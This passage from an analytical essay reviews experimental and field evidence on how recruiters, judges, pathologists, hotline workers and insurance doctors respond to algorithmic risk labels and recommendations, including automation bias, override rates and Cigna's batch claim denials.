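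One group had no AI. The others had an AI that was right 75% of the time, 85% of the time, or always. Dell'Acqua told the recruiters how accurate their AI was and let them practise with feedback before the 32 applications that counted. The figures in the table are his estimated effects added to the averages of the group without AI.

| AI | Recruiters' accuracy | Seconds per application | Clicks per application |
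|---|---:|---:|---:|
| None | 72.3% | 20.2 | 8.1 |
| Right 75% of the time | 75.4% | 30.2 | 8.7 |
| Right 85% of the time | 74.4% | 18.8 | 8.2 |
| Always right | 84.8% | 18.8 | 8.1 |

The experiment is well known for the claim that recruiters did better with the worse AI. The one-point difference in accuracy is well within the range of chance (p = 0.52). The claim rests instead on a ten-point scale that combines each decision with the recruiter's confidence in it, where the difference is borderline (p = 0.05 or 0.06, depending on the controls). Recruiters with the worse AI also spent about 50% longer on each application, which is a much clearer difference. Dell'Acqua writes that they clicked more too, but that difference is not statistically significant. Recruiters in all four groups seem to have opened about the same amount of evidence, and those with the worse AI spent longer on it.

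Recruiters with the 85% accurate AI spent about as much time as recruiters with no AI, so the good AI did not measurably reduce their attention. The metaphor of falling asleep therefore does not fit these numbers very well. The recruiters who knew their AI was wrong a quarter of the time were the group that stood out.

The recruiters with the perfect AI kept inspecting applications, although the inspection rule in the previous section predicts that people stop looking once errors become rare enough. Dell'Acqua had told them that the AI's recommendations were correct in more than 99% of cases, yet they clicked about eight times per application and rejected about 15% of its advice. One explanation is that he had paid them for an hour's work, so they lost little by looking, whereas a sales manager with forty deals to check before a meeting has less time for each one.

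Collins (2024), in *Human-AI collaboration*, draws nearly the opposite lesson from the same data. The better AI would have been right 85% of the time on its own, so the recruiters made its results about ten percentage points worse by overruling it. He would remove the recruiters from a simple prediction task like this one. He also points out that the instructions differed in wording as well as in the accuracy figure. They described the better AI as having performed "very well" and made "a few mistakes", and the worse one as having performed "well" and made "some mistakes", so nobody can tell which difference the recruiters reacted to. Collins doubts that the accuracy result would replicate but thinks the result on time is more likely to.

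In the published figures, recruiters followed the better AI in about 74% of cases and the worse one in about 53%. A recruiter is right when she follows correct advice or rejects wrong advice, so we can calculate how often recruiters followed each kind from the follow rate, their accuracy and the AI's accuracy. By this calculation, they accepted roughly half of the better AI's wrong recommendations but only about 5% of the worse AI's. The 5% is hard to believe, because recruiters misjudged more than a quarter of applicants on their own. The follow rate for recruiters using the worse AI may measure something other than simple agreement, and it would be unwise to rely on it heavily.

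### Selective adherence

Selective adherence means following a label mainly when it agrees with what the reviewer already believed. To show it, a study has to find that labels change more decisions when they agree with the reviewer's beliefs than when they contradict them. Comparing how often reviewers follow each label can suggest selective adherence where there is none. In the loan example, "high risk" raised refusals from 70% to 80%. Suppose that "low risk" raises approvals from 30% to 40%. Each label then changes 10 decisions in a hundred, but reviewers follow the unfavourable label 80% of the time and the favourable one 40% of the time.

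Wilson and colleagues varied the direction of the AI's bias in their hiring experiment. For some participants, the AI followed common American stereotypes by favouring white candidates for high-status jobs and non-white candidates for low-status ones. For others, it did the reverse. Participants' choices closely followed the AI in both directions, with little sign that they were selective about when to defer to it. Neither their stated beliefs about race and status nor their unconscious associations appeared to change this. Stereotypes may still have had some influence, because participants who took a test of their unconscious associations before choosing were 13% more likely to pick candidates who went against the stereotype.

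There is less evidence on officials. *Algorithmic Risk Assessments Can Alter Human Decision-Making Processes in High-Stakes Government Contexts* (Green and Chen, 2021) describes an earlier experiment in which 340 judges made simulated sentencing decisions. Seeing a risk assessment made the judges more likely to imprison a poor defendant and less likely to imprison a well-off one. Selective adherence could explain this result if judges accepted the assessment more readily when it confirmed what they expected of each defendant. Other explanations are also possible, because the comparison does not show whether the judges changed their estimates of the risk or the importance they gave to it.

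Following a label only when it fits an earlier belief can be reasonable. For example, a manager who has just heard a customer promise to sign on Friday has good reason to doubt an "at risk" label. The selectivity is harmful when the earlier belief comes from a stereotype or a grudge instead of evidence about the case. Experimenters therefore need to record both what the reviewer believed and where that belief came from.

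### The weight that reviewers give to risk

A label can also change a decision without changing what the reviewer believes about the case. Green and Chen tested this with 2,140 people in the United States, recruited through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks. The simulated decisions were about releasing defendants before trial and about government loans for home improvements. A court must weigh the risk of a new offence against the defendant's liberty, and a loan programme must weigh defaults against its aim of helping people with low incomes.

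Green and Chen separated people's estimates of risk from the decisions that followed. If, for example, people who have seen the software's score refuse applicants with an estimated 30% chance of default more often than people who have made the same estimate without seeing it, the score has also changed how much risk they are willing to accept.

The scores made participants' predictions more accurate, but they also made participants more cautious in the loan decisions at every level of perceived risk, which reduced the aid granted by 8.3%. In the pretrial decisions, participants reacted more strongly to increases in perceived risk, which raised the racial disparity in detention by 1.9%. Participants changed the policy without being asked to, and they may not have noticed.

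This experiment's structure is the closest in this section to a bare status field, because a risk score does not name an action and the participants had to decide about something other than the score. A manager who sees "at risk" might correctly judge the chance of losing the deal and still give that risk too much weight against, for example, the customer's value over ten years. A firm that checks only whether the labels improve its forecasts would miss this error.

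McLaughlin and Spiess's costly-disagreement model offers one explanation, but these participants had no superior to blame them, so the extra loss would have to be psychological. Another possible explanation is that seeing a risk score makes people think more about risk.

### Experts, numbers and thresholds

In *Stuck on Suggestions*, Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026) asked 28 pathology specialists to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in 20 images, first alone and two weeks later with an AI's estimate on the screen. The AI was a working model, and about half of its results contained substantial errors. With its help, the specialists' average distance from the correct percentage fell from 13.6 to 11.7 percentage points. When they had only ten seconds for each image, it fell from 15.3 to 12.2.

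Rosbach and colleagues found that the AI clearly improved specialists' percentage estimates, but this benefit did not appear when they looked at changes of category. They used a threshold of 25%, the share of tumour cells that a sample needs for direct DNA sequencing, and counted how often specialists moved their estimates across it to agree with the AI. Specialists did so in 67 of 560 assessments, replacing a wrong answer with a right one in 29 and a right answer with a wrong one in 38. Chance could easily produce a difference of that size. A firm that tests a score but displays only a label should therefore test the label separately.

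Rosbach and colleagues report the 38 harmful changes as an automation bias rate of 7%, similar to the 6% to 11% in older medical studies. The 7% is a share of all 560 assessments, including those where no harmful change was possible because the AI was right or the specialist was already wrong. If, for example, the specialist was initially right and the AI wrong in 100 assessments, the rate of harmful changes among those would be 38%. However, no group repeated the task without AI, and people rarely give exactly the same estimates two weeks apart, so some of the 38 changes might have happened anyway.

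The AI also influenced specialists who did not adopt its answer. Rosbach and colleagues modelled the final estimate as a weighted mix of the specialist's first estimate and the AI's, and found weights of 0.55 and 0.44. Ignoring the model's constant term, a specialist who first said 20% and then saw an AI estimate of 40% would end up at about 29%, on the other side of the threshold. Giving advice about half the weight is reasonable if the advice is independent and as good as one's own judgement. However, the specialists also moved towards the AI's estimates when these were poor, though by less.

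Under time pressure, the weight specialists gave the AI rose from 0.41 to 0.48. There were 19 harmful changes in each condition, but under time pressure the answers in those cases were further from the truth, by 28 points on average instead of 19. More experienced specialists relied less on the AI. Specialists who felt more confident while using it relied on it more, which is one more reason not to treat a reviewer's confidence as a sign that she has checked.

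### Errors in plain view

A reviewer who opens the evidence may still miss the error in it. *Bias in the Loop* (Beck, Eckman and colleagues, 2025) reports the annotation experiment with 2,784 participants mentioned in the introduction. Each screen showed the rules, a table of greenhouse gas emissions from a company report and a figure "according to the AI". Participants had to mark the figure as correct or incorrect, and did not have to open anything to check it.

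Participants caught 82% of garbled numbers and about 77% of figures from the wrong year or the wrong category of emissions, but only 31% of the errors that required them to understand the rules. In the first example of the inspection rule, if the chance of catching a mistake fell from 80% to 31%, the value of looking would fall from 16 to 6.2. That is less than the cost of 10, so the reviewer should not open the file. A wrong "at risk" label is probably more like the difficult errors than the garbled numbers, because checking it takes judgement about what the customer meant.

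Half of the participants had to type in the right figure whenever they rejected the AI's. The extra work made them correct fewer wrong figures, but also reject fewer correct ones. Their overall accuracy was slightly higher, at 68% compared with 66%, but the difference disappears once Beck and colleagues control for participants' characteristics. Making overrides more laborious can prevent both good and bad ones, and which it prevents more of depends on how often the labels are right.

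Two other results don't fit well with the idea that reviewers adjust their checking to what they stand to gain. A bonus for the most accurate tenth of participants had no effect, and it made no difference whether the AI's first three figures were all correct or all wrong. The bonus was only 75 pence, though, and participants may not have noticed the early errors, so neither result disproves the idea. Participants' attitudes to AI, mentioned in the introduction, mattered more. But every participant saw AI suggestions, so the experiment cannot show how many of the mistakes people would have made without them.

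### The form of the label and the closed file

None of these experiments keeps the information the same and changes only its form. A direct test would show the same 35% chance of failure to one group as "35%", to another as "medium" and to a third as an amber dot, and give everyone a key explaining the words and colours. If the groups decided differently, the difference would be due to the form. Rosbach and colleagues applied their threshold only after the specialists had answered, so their results do not show what a specialist would have done with a label such as "above 25%".

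In the Sandia experiment, the experts' accuracy fell when a machine-learning model wrongly marked a classified excerpt as unclassified and showed a list of terms, highlighted words and a score with the label. Their accuracy did not fall significantly when a second, rule-based model made the same mistake and showed no highlighting or rules from the guide. Stites and colleagues conclude that the experts treated the additional material as evidence. However, the two labels differed in the information they carried as well as in form, and 14 participants are too few to confirm this. The result is still a warning about sales software that puts a short rationale beside each label, because a manager may feel that she has seen the evidence when she has only read the software's account of it.

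We also learn little from these experiments about whether people open the evidence. Dell'Acqua reports clicks. Stites and colleagues counted clicks on the classification guide in their second experiment but did not report the results. In the hiring and emissions experiments, the evidence was already on the screen, so they show how people decide when they see the label and the evidence together. Those conditions are more favourable than a list of forty labels with the transcripts two clicks away.

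### How an experiment can create its own result

The usual criticism of these experiments is that participants have little at stake. Stites and colleagues assured their experts that nobody would release a document because of their answers, and Dell'Acqua's recruiters could lose at most a $20 bonus. It is unclear which way this distorts the results, because penalties can make reviewers both read more and disagree less, as the previous section explained.

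Green and Chen's use of lay participants is a more serious limitation. They respond that judges and financial professionals show many of the same biases, and that participants in their earlier experiments behaved similarly to real judges. The pathologists and the Sandia experts also changed their decisions in response to wrong advice, so expertise does not fully protect against it. But experience seems to reduce deference. It did among the pathologists, and Dell'Acqua's more experienced recruiters gained less from the perfect AI, which suggests that they overruled it more. Experienced account managers may therefore follow a status field less readily than the results from lay people suggest.

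The error rates are often artificial too. A third of the suggestions in the first Sandia experiment were wrong, as were four of the seven that Beck and colleagues scored. Few firms would knowingly keep a label that was wrong so often. Stites and colleagues note that people tend to miss rare events, which suggests that a reviewer would catch a smaller share of errors in a system that seldom makes them. The experiments also used older software, so they can't show how accurate current models are, but their findings on how people reacted to it are still useful.

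Raji and Liu (2025), in *Evaluating Prediction-based Interventions with Human Decision Makers In Mind*, object that experimenters usually assume a label shown on one case has no effect on how the same person decides another. They argue that people form habits across cases, and that the design of the experiment shapes those habits. They model three possibilities: people may respond more to labels they see on most cases, less to warnings when there are too many to act on, and less to software they have seen make mistakes.

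A properly randomised experiment can underestimate the software's effect if a judge follows its advice more often when she sees it on more of her cases. Suppose that following the software every time would raise her detention rate by 20 percentage points, and that she follows it in 50% of disagreements when she sees its advice on half of her cases and in 70% when she sees it on all of them. An experiment that shows her the advice on half of her cases would measure an effect of 10 points. If the court then adopted the software for every case, the effect would be 14 points, so the experiment would have underestimated it by more than a quarter.

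The experiment can also overstate the effect. Suppose instead that the share of disagreements in which she follows the software starts at 70% and falls by 0.4 percentage points for each percentage point of her cases that carry a warning. If the software gives a high-risk warning in half of the cases it scores, she follows it in 60% of disagreements during the experiment and in 50% after the full launch. The experiment measures an effect of 12 points, but the effect in the court after the full launch is 10 points.

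Raji and Liu simulated these habits with data from a real trial in Dane County, Wisconsin, in which one judge saw risk scores on alternate cases. Changing only how the labels were distributed among simulated judges changed the estimated effect on decisions by up to a factor of ten for some groups of defendants and hardly at all for others. Raji and Liu assumed the habits and did not observe them in the judge. Beck and colleagues found no sign that early errors made people more suspicious, which is weak evidence against the third habit.

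The objection matters especially for status fields, because they usually appear on every record, all day, for years. An experiment that shows a label on some cases for half an hour cannot reproduce that exposure. Raji and Liu recommend randomising by decision-maker as well as by case, so that some people see labels on all their cases and others on none. A sales firm could do this by switching the "at risk" field off for half of its managers for three months, although it would need enough managers for the differences between them to average out.

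## Natural experiments and randomised trials in working institutions

A judge setting bail or a call worker deciding whether to investigate a family has a real stake in the decision, which critics of laboratory experiments usually say participants lack. Researchers can seldom choose which labels such people see, so they look for an event that divided similar cases almost at random, such as a new law, a software fault or a court rota.

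### Comparing cases on either side of a threshold

Suppose again that software marks a deal "at risk" when its estimated chance of failing is above 30%. A deal at 29.9% and a deal at 30.1% are nearly alike, but only the second carries the label. If managers withdraw the specialist from 10% of the deals just below the threshold and from 25% of those just above it, the jump of 15 percentage points must come from the label, because the deals themselves hardly differ. Economists call this method regression discontinuity. If $x$ is the score, $c$ the threshold and $Y$ the decision (1 if the manager withdraws the specialist, 0 if not), the method estimates

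$$\lim_{x \downarrow c} E[Y \mid x] \; - \; \lim_{x \uparrow c} E[Y \mid x],$$

which is the share of withdrawals just above the threshold minus the share just below it.

The method works only if nothing else changes at the threshold. If the system also emails the sales director about every deal above 30%, the jump combines the effects of the label and the email. The method also fails if people can move a score across the threshold. Salespeople who know the threshold might edit the inputs for their favourite deals, and the deals just below 30% would then differ from those just above it in more than their labels.

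Even a clean result applies only to deals near 30%, not to deals at 90%. It also compares one label with another, so it does not show what managers would do without the field.

A date can also serve as the threshold. Sloan, Naufal and Caspers, in *The Effect of Risk Assessment Scores on Judicial Behavior and Defendant Outcomes*, compared defendants booked just before and just after a risk score came into use. Once the score was in use, courts released more defendants without requiring money and detained fewer before trial, mainly because they treated poor defendants differently. This comparison measures the combined effect of everything that changed on that date. If a court introduces a score and a recommendation on the same day, researchers cannot tell from this comparison which one mattered.

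### Kentucky, where only the recommendation was new

In *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, Albright (2025) studied bail decisions in Kentucky, where risk labels and recommendations were introduced separately. Within 24 hours of an arrest, a court officer phoned a judge, who set bail in a few minutes. The officer had a checklist that gave points for things like a missed court date or a pending case. A total of 0 to 5 points meant "low" risk, 6 to 13 "moderate" and 14 to 24 "high". Judges heard the level but not the points.

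On 8 June 2011, a state law added a recommendation that judges release low-risk and moderate-risk defendants without requiring money (Albright's "lenient bail"). The law contained no recommendation for high-risk defendants, and the points were calculated as before. A judge could override the recommendation by giving the officer a reason as short as "flight risk".

The legislature recommended lenient bail for scores below 14 points because it wanted more people released, not because the risk model implied that cutoff. About 90% of cases were low or moderate risk, but judges had granted lenient bail in only 32% of cases. To match what judges were already doing, the legislature would have had to recommend lenient bail only below 4 points.

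Albright's first design, difference-in-differences, compares the change in lenient bail among low-risk and moderate-risk defendants with the change among high-risk defendants, for whom no recommendation existed before or after the law. In about 131,000 cases, lenient bail rose by 15 percentage points more in the first group, an increase of about half from a starting level of 31%. The design assumes that rates in the two groups would have moved in parallel without the law, as they did in the short period before it.

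The second design uses only defendants near a threshold. After the law, a defendant with 13 points was 12.7 percentage points more likely to get lenient bail than one with 14. Besides getting different recommendations, the two had different labels, "moderate" at 13 points and "high" at 14. The share of defendants with an earlier felony conviction also rose from about 40% at 13 points to about 60% at 14. The differences in labels and convictions already existed before June 2011, so Albright subtracted the earlier gap in lenient bail from the later one.

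| Boundary | What the law changed there | Jump in lenient bail before the law | Jump after the law | Difference |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Low to moderate | Nothing, since both levels got the recommendation | 7.9 points | 9.9 points | 2.0 points |
| Moderate to high | Only "moderate" got the recommendation | 6.5 points | 12.7 points | 6.2 points |

Only 16% of defendants with 14 points got lenient bail, so an extra 6.2 points is an increase of almost 40%.

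One complication remains. Before the law, judges could set bail without hearing the risk level, and afterwards officers had to mention it. Part of the 6.2 points may therefore come from judges who were hearing the level for the first time. Albright used the low-to-moderate boundary to estimate how many there were. If judges react to a level in the same way whenever they hear it, the ratio of the two jumps there, 7.9 to 9.9, means that they had used the levels in about 80% of cases before the law. The effect of the recommendation is then

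$$R = 6.2 - 0.2L,$$

where $L$ is the effect of hearing "moderate" instead of "high". Albright calculated that $L$ lies between 0 and 8.1 points, so $R$ lies between 4.6 and 6.2. For these marginal cases, the recommendation alone raised lenient decisions by 30% to 40%.

Albright also looked at people arrested for minor offences who had no points. Any judge would recognise them as low risk without a checklist, so hearing the risk level should have made little difference. The share given lenient bail still rose by about 15 percentage points, from 66%.

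These results are hard to explain if recommendations only give judges information. The recommendation followed mechanically from the risk level, so a judge who knew the level learned nothing new about the defendant. Albright argues that the recommendation reduced the judge's liability, because a judge who follows the state's advice can share the blame if the defendant commits another crime. Albright's formal model is close to McLaughlin and Spiess's, in which disagreeing with a recommendation carries a penalty.

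Albright did not measure blame, however, and other explanations also fit. Judges may have followed the recommendation because they thought the legislature was entitled to set the policy, or because agreeing was slightly easier than giving a reason. The data cover less than three months before the law, so the estimates of the earlier jumps are imprecise.

The first row of the table is the closest to a bare status field, because before the law neither "low" nor "moderate" came with a recommendation. Defendants just inside the "low" range were still about 8 percentage points more likely to get lenient bail. Some of this may reflect a real difference between defendants with scores of 5 and 6. But judges heard only the level, and the level seems to have changed their decisions.

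### Broward County and Virginia

In Broward County, Florida, judges receive scores from COMPAS, a commercial tool that predicts reoffending. Cowgill ran a regression discontinuity study at the thresholds between the tool's risk labels, and Albright cites the result as evidence that changing the label affects criminal proceedings.

In *Algorithms in Judges' Hands* (UCLA Law Review), Bahl, Topaz and colleagues compared more than ten thousand court records from before and after a county adopted COMPAS risk scores. Once judges had the scores, they were much less likely to confine low-scoring defendants than comparable defendants had been before, and much more likely to confine high-scoring ones. Confinement fell overall for both Black and white defendants, but the gap between them widened because Black defendants had higher scores. A firm that introduced customer labels could likewise treat customers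 better on average while widening the difference between groups.

Bahl and colleagues decided what to hold constant by drawing a diagram of the factors they believed influenced confinement. If the diagram omits something else that changed at about the same time, such as a new policy among prosecutors, their comparison attributes the effect of that change to COMPAS. Cowgill's design avoids this problem, but its results apply only to people near a threshold.

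In *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans*, Stevenson and Doleac (2019) studied a tool that Virginia's courts adopted in the early 2000s. For nonviolent crimes, a score below a cut-off produced a recommendation to keep the offender out of jail or prison. Offenders just below the cut-off were 6 percentage points less likely to be locked up than those just above it, and their sentences were about 23% shorter. But judges followed fewer than half of these recommendations.

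The state had hoped to lock up fewer nonviolent offenders, but total incarceration did not change because judges gave shorter sentences to people with low scores and longer ones to people with high scores. Stevenson and Doleac found no robust evidence that reoffending fell either. Judges also appeared to use the scores less over time, which suggests that they did not find them useful. An evaluation in the first months would have missed this decline. Similarly, an early evaluation of a new status field could miss that managers start to ignore it after one quarter.

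Much of the judges' resistance concerned age. Young people are more likely to reoffend, so the tool gave them high scores, but courts have long treated youth as a reason for leniency. Stevenson and Doleac estimate that the tool raised young defendants' chance of incarceration by 4 percentage points relative to older ones, and that full compliance would have raised it by 15. These judges may have assessed the risk correctly, but they also aimed to be lenient with young defendants, which the score did not take into account.

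In the courts where the tool had the most influence, judges were more lenient towards white defendants with high scores than towards Black defendants with the same scores, and the racial gap in sentences grew. This looks like selective adherence, but the unequal treatment does not prove it, because Virginia's judges had also sentenced Black defendants more harshly without the tool. The growth of the gap is better evidence, although the recommendations themselves caused part of it.

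### Coloured applicants and labelled pupils

Hoffman, Kahn and Li studied a setting closer to ordinary office work, where hiring managers saw job applicants rated green, yellow or red and could make exceptions to the ratings. *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) summarises the study as finding that managers who often overrode the ratings ended up with worse hires.

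Because this finding compares managers, inferring the value of a single exception from it requires care. Suppose one manager hires for a night shift that most applicants labelled green refuse. She has to hire applicants labelled yellow, and people leave night shifts sooner whatever their label. She will make many exceptions and get poor results even if each exception was the best choice available. A fair comparison needs managers who fill similar jobs from similar applicants. If that condition holds, the finding is a reason for caution at firms that expect overrides to correct labelling mistakes.

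Perdomo and colleagues studied the early-warning labels that Wisconsin schools receive for pupils at risk of dropping out, and found that the labels had little effect. Teachers may never have looked at the labels, or may have learned nothing new from them about pupils they saw every day. They may also have had no tutor or counsellor to offer, or have offered help that did not work. Similarly, a firm whose "at risk" field has no effect on customer losses needs to find out what managers did after they saw the label before it blames the software.

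### A child-abuse hotline with faulty scores

Natural experiments that use thresholds rely on labels that work as designed. But in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, software showed some people the wrong score, which gave researchers a rare chance to see whether those people noticed.

The county's call workers decide whether a report of possible child abuse or neglect needs an investigation. Since August 2016, a tool has given them a score from 1 to 20 based on county records. One of the tool's models estimates the risk that the authorities will remove a child from their home, and another estimates the risk that someone will call about the child again. The worker sees the highest score that either model gives to any child in the case. If a child's removal score is 18 or more, the tool also adds a flag, and a worker who wants to close the case without an investigation needs a supervisor's approval.

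After the launch, the county discovered that some database queries had wrongly returned zeros, so the tool could score a family with a long history as if it had none. Most of the displayed scores were right or nearly right. In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020) later calculated what the scores should have been and compared them with the workers' decisions.

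The workers treated cases with the same displayed score differently, so they were not following the screen blindly. Among cases with a displayed score of 11 to 15, they sent almost 60% for investigation when the true score was higher than the displayed one, and about 30% otherwise. The investigators then offered services to more than half of the families whose scores had been underestimated and to 15% of the others. Cases that should have had a flag were about equally likely to be investigated whatever the screen showed, even when the displayed removal score was more than 12 points too low.

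Workers also rejected some mistaken flags, even though closing a flagged case required a supervisor's approval. They sent 66% of all flagged cases for investigation, but only 57% of those flagged by mistake.

In a later, fuller version of the paper, Fogliato, De-Arteaga and Chouldechova are more cautious. They could not use regression discontinuity, because the tool's inputs come in discrete steps and cases on either side of a threshold may differ in important ways, so they used a regression that controls for the month, the worker and the type of allegation. For cases with the same true score, the odds of an investigation were about 1.7 times as high when the displayed score was too low as when it was correct. A falsely reassuring score is unlikely to have made workers more worried, so the fault probably did not occur at random and affected families at greater risk than even their true scores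 indicated.

The study therefore shows that workers used other information, but not that the wrong scores had no influence. If workers had seen the correct scores, they might, for example, have investigated 70% of the underestimated cases instead of 60%. An offer of services is also an imperfect test of whether an investigation was needed, because it is another official's judgement.

In the fuller analysis, cases with a mistaken flag had about 2.4 times the odds of an investigation compared with similar cases without a flag, and the investigations seemed less likely to lead to services. Fogliato and colleagues see this as a hint of commission errors. This is consistent with the earlier figures, because workers can trust a wrong flag less than a right one and still trust it too much. But neither finding about mistaken flags is secure, because the data contain only 41 of them. A rate of 57%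 among 41 cases has a margin of error of about 15 percentage points either way.

The workers took the tool's flags into account. The share of cases they investigated rose from 65% before the launch to 77% afterwards among those that qualified for a flag or would have done, and fell from 61% to 49% among other cases. With the tool available, workers investigated 62% of cases involving Black children and 53% of cases involving other children. This 9-point gap was the same as before the launch, and smaller than the 15-point gap that would have resulted if the tool had chosen the same number of cases by itself.

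### Judges who overrule software that works

Catching a faulty score is easier than improving on a sound one. A hotline worker who sees a low score, such as 3, for a family with several earlier investigations has an obvious reason to doubt the score. To improve on a score calculated from the right records, a reviewer has to predict better than the software or have relevant information that the software lacks.

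Angelova and colleagues studied pretrial release decisions in a large city in the mid-Atlantic region of the United States. Judges there receive a report with a recommendation and two risk scores from 1 to 6, one for missing a court date and one for a new arrest. The highest score for a new arrest produces a recommendation to detain. At that threshold, the release rate falls by nearly 14 percentage points, which shows that judges respond to the recommendation. They also override it in 12% of cases where the software recommends release and 54% of cases where it recommends detention.

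To make the comparison fair, Angelova and colleagues compared each judge with the software at the same release rate, because a judge who releases more people will usually release some riskier ones. For a judge who released 85% of defendants, they estimated how many would have missed court or been arrested again if the court had instead released the 85% with the lowest scores.

The software would have released some people whom the judge jailed, and nobody knows what those people would have done if released. Angelova and colleagues estimated this from other judges' cases. The court assigns cases by a rota, so judges who work the same shifts see similar defendants, and some release nearly everyone with a low score. The researchers compared results across judges with different release rates and extrapolated to a release rate of 100% for each range of scores.

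Angelova and colleagues found that 90% of the 62 judges did worse than the software and the other 10% did better. On average, misconduct among released defendants was 2.4 percentage points higher than it would have been under the software at the same release rate. They also estimate that 69% of the judges did worse than if they had released people at random, but this figure has a standard error of 14 points, compared with 6 points for the 90% figure.

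The better judges overrode the software about as often as the others, which is a reason not to treat a high override rate as a sign of poor judgement. They were no more experienced, but they differed in how they used information that the software lacked. In a survey, they gave more importance to defendants' mental health, substance abuse and finances, while the weaker judges gave far more importance to demographic factors such as race. Former police officers were 25 percentage points less likely to be in the better group.

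The conclusion depends on what counts as a good decision. By law, these judges may consider only the risk of misconduct before trial, and the results were similar for different kinds of misconduct and different groups of defendants. Virginia's judges were sentencing people and could properly consider a defendant's youth, so a comparison based only on reoffending would have made some of their overrides look worse than they were. The same problem often arises with status fields. For example, a manager may keep a specialist on a deal marked "at risk" because the customer will matter more next year. That decision looks wrong if the firm counts only this year's contract.

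### Why the results differ

The results of these studies differ partly because some labels name an action and others do not. In Kentucky, the recommendation had an effect beyond that of the risk level. Albright also cites Hausman's study of US immigration detention, where release rates fell by half after the agency removed release recommendations from its software. The agency changed the predictions at the same time, so that study cannot separate the effects of the two changes.

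But the jump between "low" and "moderate" in Kentucky shows that a label without a recommendation can also matter. This may be because the judge, on the telephone, had to choose immediately between a few fixed options, and a risk level was easy to translate into one of them. A teacher who sees that a pupil is at risk doesn't have to make such a choice. Most status fields are more like the teacher's label, but they become more like the judge's when people in a meeting go through a list of red deals and have to decide which to drop.

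The direction of a label's influence seems to depend on who bears the blame for a mistake. If a hotline worker closes a case because of a low score and the child is then hurt, the score is a poor excuse. Investigating a family unnecessarily is less likely to cause a scandal. This fits the workers' readiness to ignore scores that were too low, the hint that they followed mistaken flags, and McLaughlin and Spiess's prediction that labels that warn have more influence than labels that reassure.

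In Kentucky, reassuring labels had a large effect, probably because the legislature backed them. Similarly, Virginia's tool for sex offenders was designed only to permit longer sentences for those with high scores, but sentences fell on average after its introduction. Stevenson and Doleac suggest that a low score protected judges from political attack if they were lenient. Several judges told them that releasing someone who reoffends is worse for a judge than jailing someone who would not have reoffended.

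Recommendations can affect decisions in the same way without software. In Maryland, people sometimes made arithmetic errors when calculating recommended criminal sentences. According to Fogliato and colleagues, a study by Bushway and others found that judges were more lenient when the mistaken recommendation for a violent crime was too low, but tended to discount recommendations that were too high. A manager's freedom to trust a green label may similarly depend on whether her director accepts "the system showed green" as an explanation.

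Blame may also affect judges when no recommendation has changed. Angelova and colleagues found that the weaker judges detained more low-risk defendants after hearing a case in which someone else on pretrial release had been arrested for a serious violent crime. The researchers treat this as an overreaction to a vivid event, but Albright points out that it could also be a response to increased public scrutiny. A sales manager who has just lost a large account might become stricter with every deal labelled amber for either reason.

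The other evidence available to a reviewer also matters. The hotline workers heard the call and could look up the family's correct history in the county's database while the tool was reading zeros instead. The judges in Angelova and colleagues' study usually decided from the risk report before the hearing began. The report included some facts that the software did not use, such as a description of the charges, but no separate copy of the criminal record against which a judge could check the score.

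De-Arteaga and colleagues think the hotline tool's lack of an explanation may have helped too. Workers shown a list of the inputs might have noticed the zeros, but they might also have decided that they did not need to look at the original records. A rationale beside a sales label may repeat the label's mistake, because both come from the same reading of the calls.

Grimon and Mills's randomised trial in child protection tests whether a tool that summarises some of the evidence in a score can free workers' attention for the rest of the file. If it does, workers may agree with the score less often and still make better decisions, because they spend their time on facts the score leaves out. Such a tool would look like a failure if it were judged only by agreement rates, so a trial has to track what happens to the children as well as what the workers decide.

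Many of the hotline workers had also learned to judge cases before the tool existed, so they knew how to read the raw records. De-Arteaga and colleagues leave open whether people hired after the launch would catch the same errors. This matters at least as much for sentiment fields. Managers can tell when "negative" is wrong after years of listening to customer calls, but they may not know what to listen for if they have always sorted customers by the label.

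## Logs and audits of what reviewers opened, overrode and missed

In Allegheny County, a software fault let researchers work out which scores were wrong. Most organisations have only the logs their systems keep. These can show which files a reviewer opened, how long she spent on each case, which labels she overrode and which decisions were later reversed on appeal. Logs cover real work, often every case over several years, but they don't record what the reviewer would have decided without the label, and they rarely record whether the label was right.

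Records of which files a reviewer opened, and for how long, are better evidence that she didn't inspect something than that she did. If a manager never opened the transcripts of three calls, and had no other way to read or hear them, she did not inspect them. But if she had them open for four minutes, she may have read them or been doing something else. Some systems log only changes to a record, so a reviewer who reads everything and agrees with the label looks the same in the log as one who reads nothing.

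### What forty overrides can mean

Organisations often treat overrides as a sign that people are checking. Suppose reviewers handle 1,000 labels, each leading to one of two decisions, and override 40.

| Wrong labels | Wrong labels caught | Correct labels rejected | Overrides | Wrong final decisions |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 50 | 40 (80%) | 0 | 40 | 10 |
| 200 | 40 (20%) | 0 | 40 | 160 |
| 50 | 0 | 40 | 40 | 90 |

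The override rate is 4% in all three rows. In the first, the reviewers catch most of the errors. In the second, the labels are four times as bad and 160 errors pass. In the third, the reviewers would have done better to accept every label. If $w$ is the share of labels that are wrong, $c$ the share of wrong labels that reviewers catch and $v$ the share of correct labels that they reject, the override rate is

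$$wc + v(1-w).$$

One number cannot determine three unknowns.

A change in the override rate is just as ambiguous. In the earlier inspection example, the reviewer caught 80% of wrong labels when 10% of labels were wrong, but stopped checking when that share fell to 5%. Her override rate therefore fell from 8% to zero. A vendor could present this as proof that the labels had become reliable, even though more of her decisions were now wrong.

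The organisation can learn more by having someone who has not seen the label re-examine a random sample of the accepted cases. In a sample of 100, that person would find on average about one error in the first row, 17 in the second and five in the third. The organisation can also plant wrong labels to measure how many errors reviewers catch.

### Cigna's batches of denials

The US health insurer Cigna uses a system called PxDx, short for "procedure to diagnosis", to check bills for certain tests and treatments. The software checks whether the diagnosis code on the bill is one for which Cigna considers the procedure medically necessary. If it is, the software pays the bill. If not, the claim goes to a Cigna doctor, who can sign a denial.

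In March 2023, ProPublica and The Capitol Forum reported on internal records of this process. Over two months in 2022, Cigna's doctors denied more than 300,000 claims, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. One doctor rejected 121,000 claims in two months, which would take about 40 hours at that pace. Former employees said that the doctors signed denials in batches without seeing patient records. "It takes all of 10 seconds to do 50 at a time," one former doctor said. Alan Muney, who led the team that created the system, also said that no doctor or nurse reviewed these claims.

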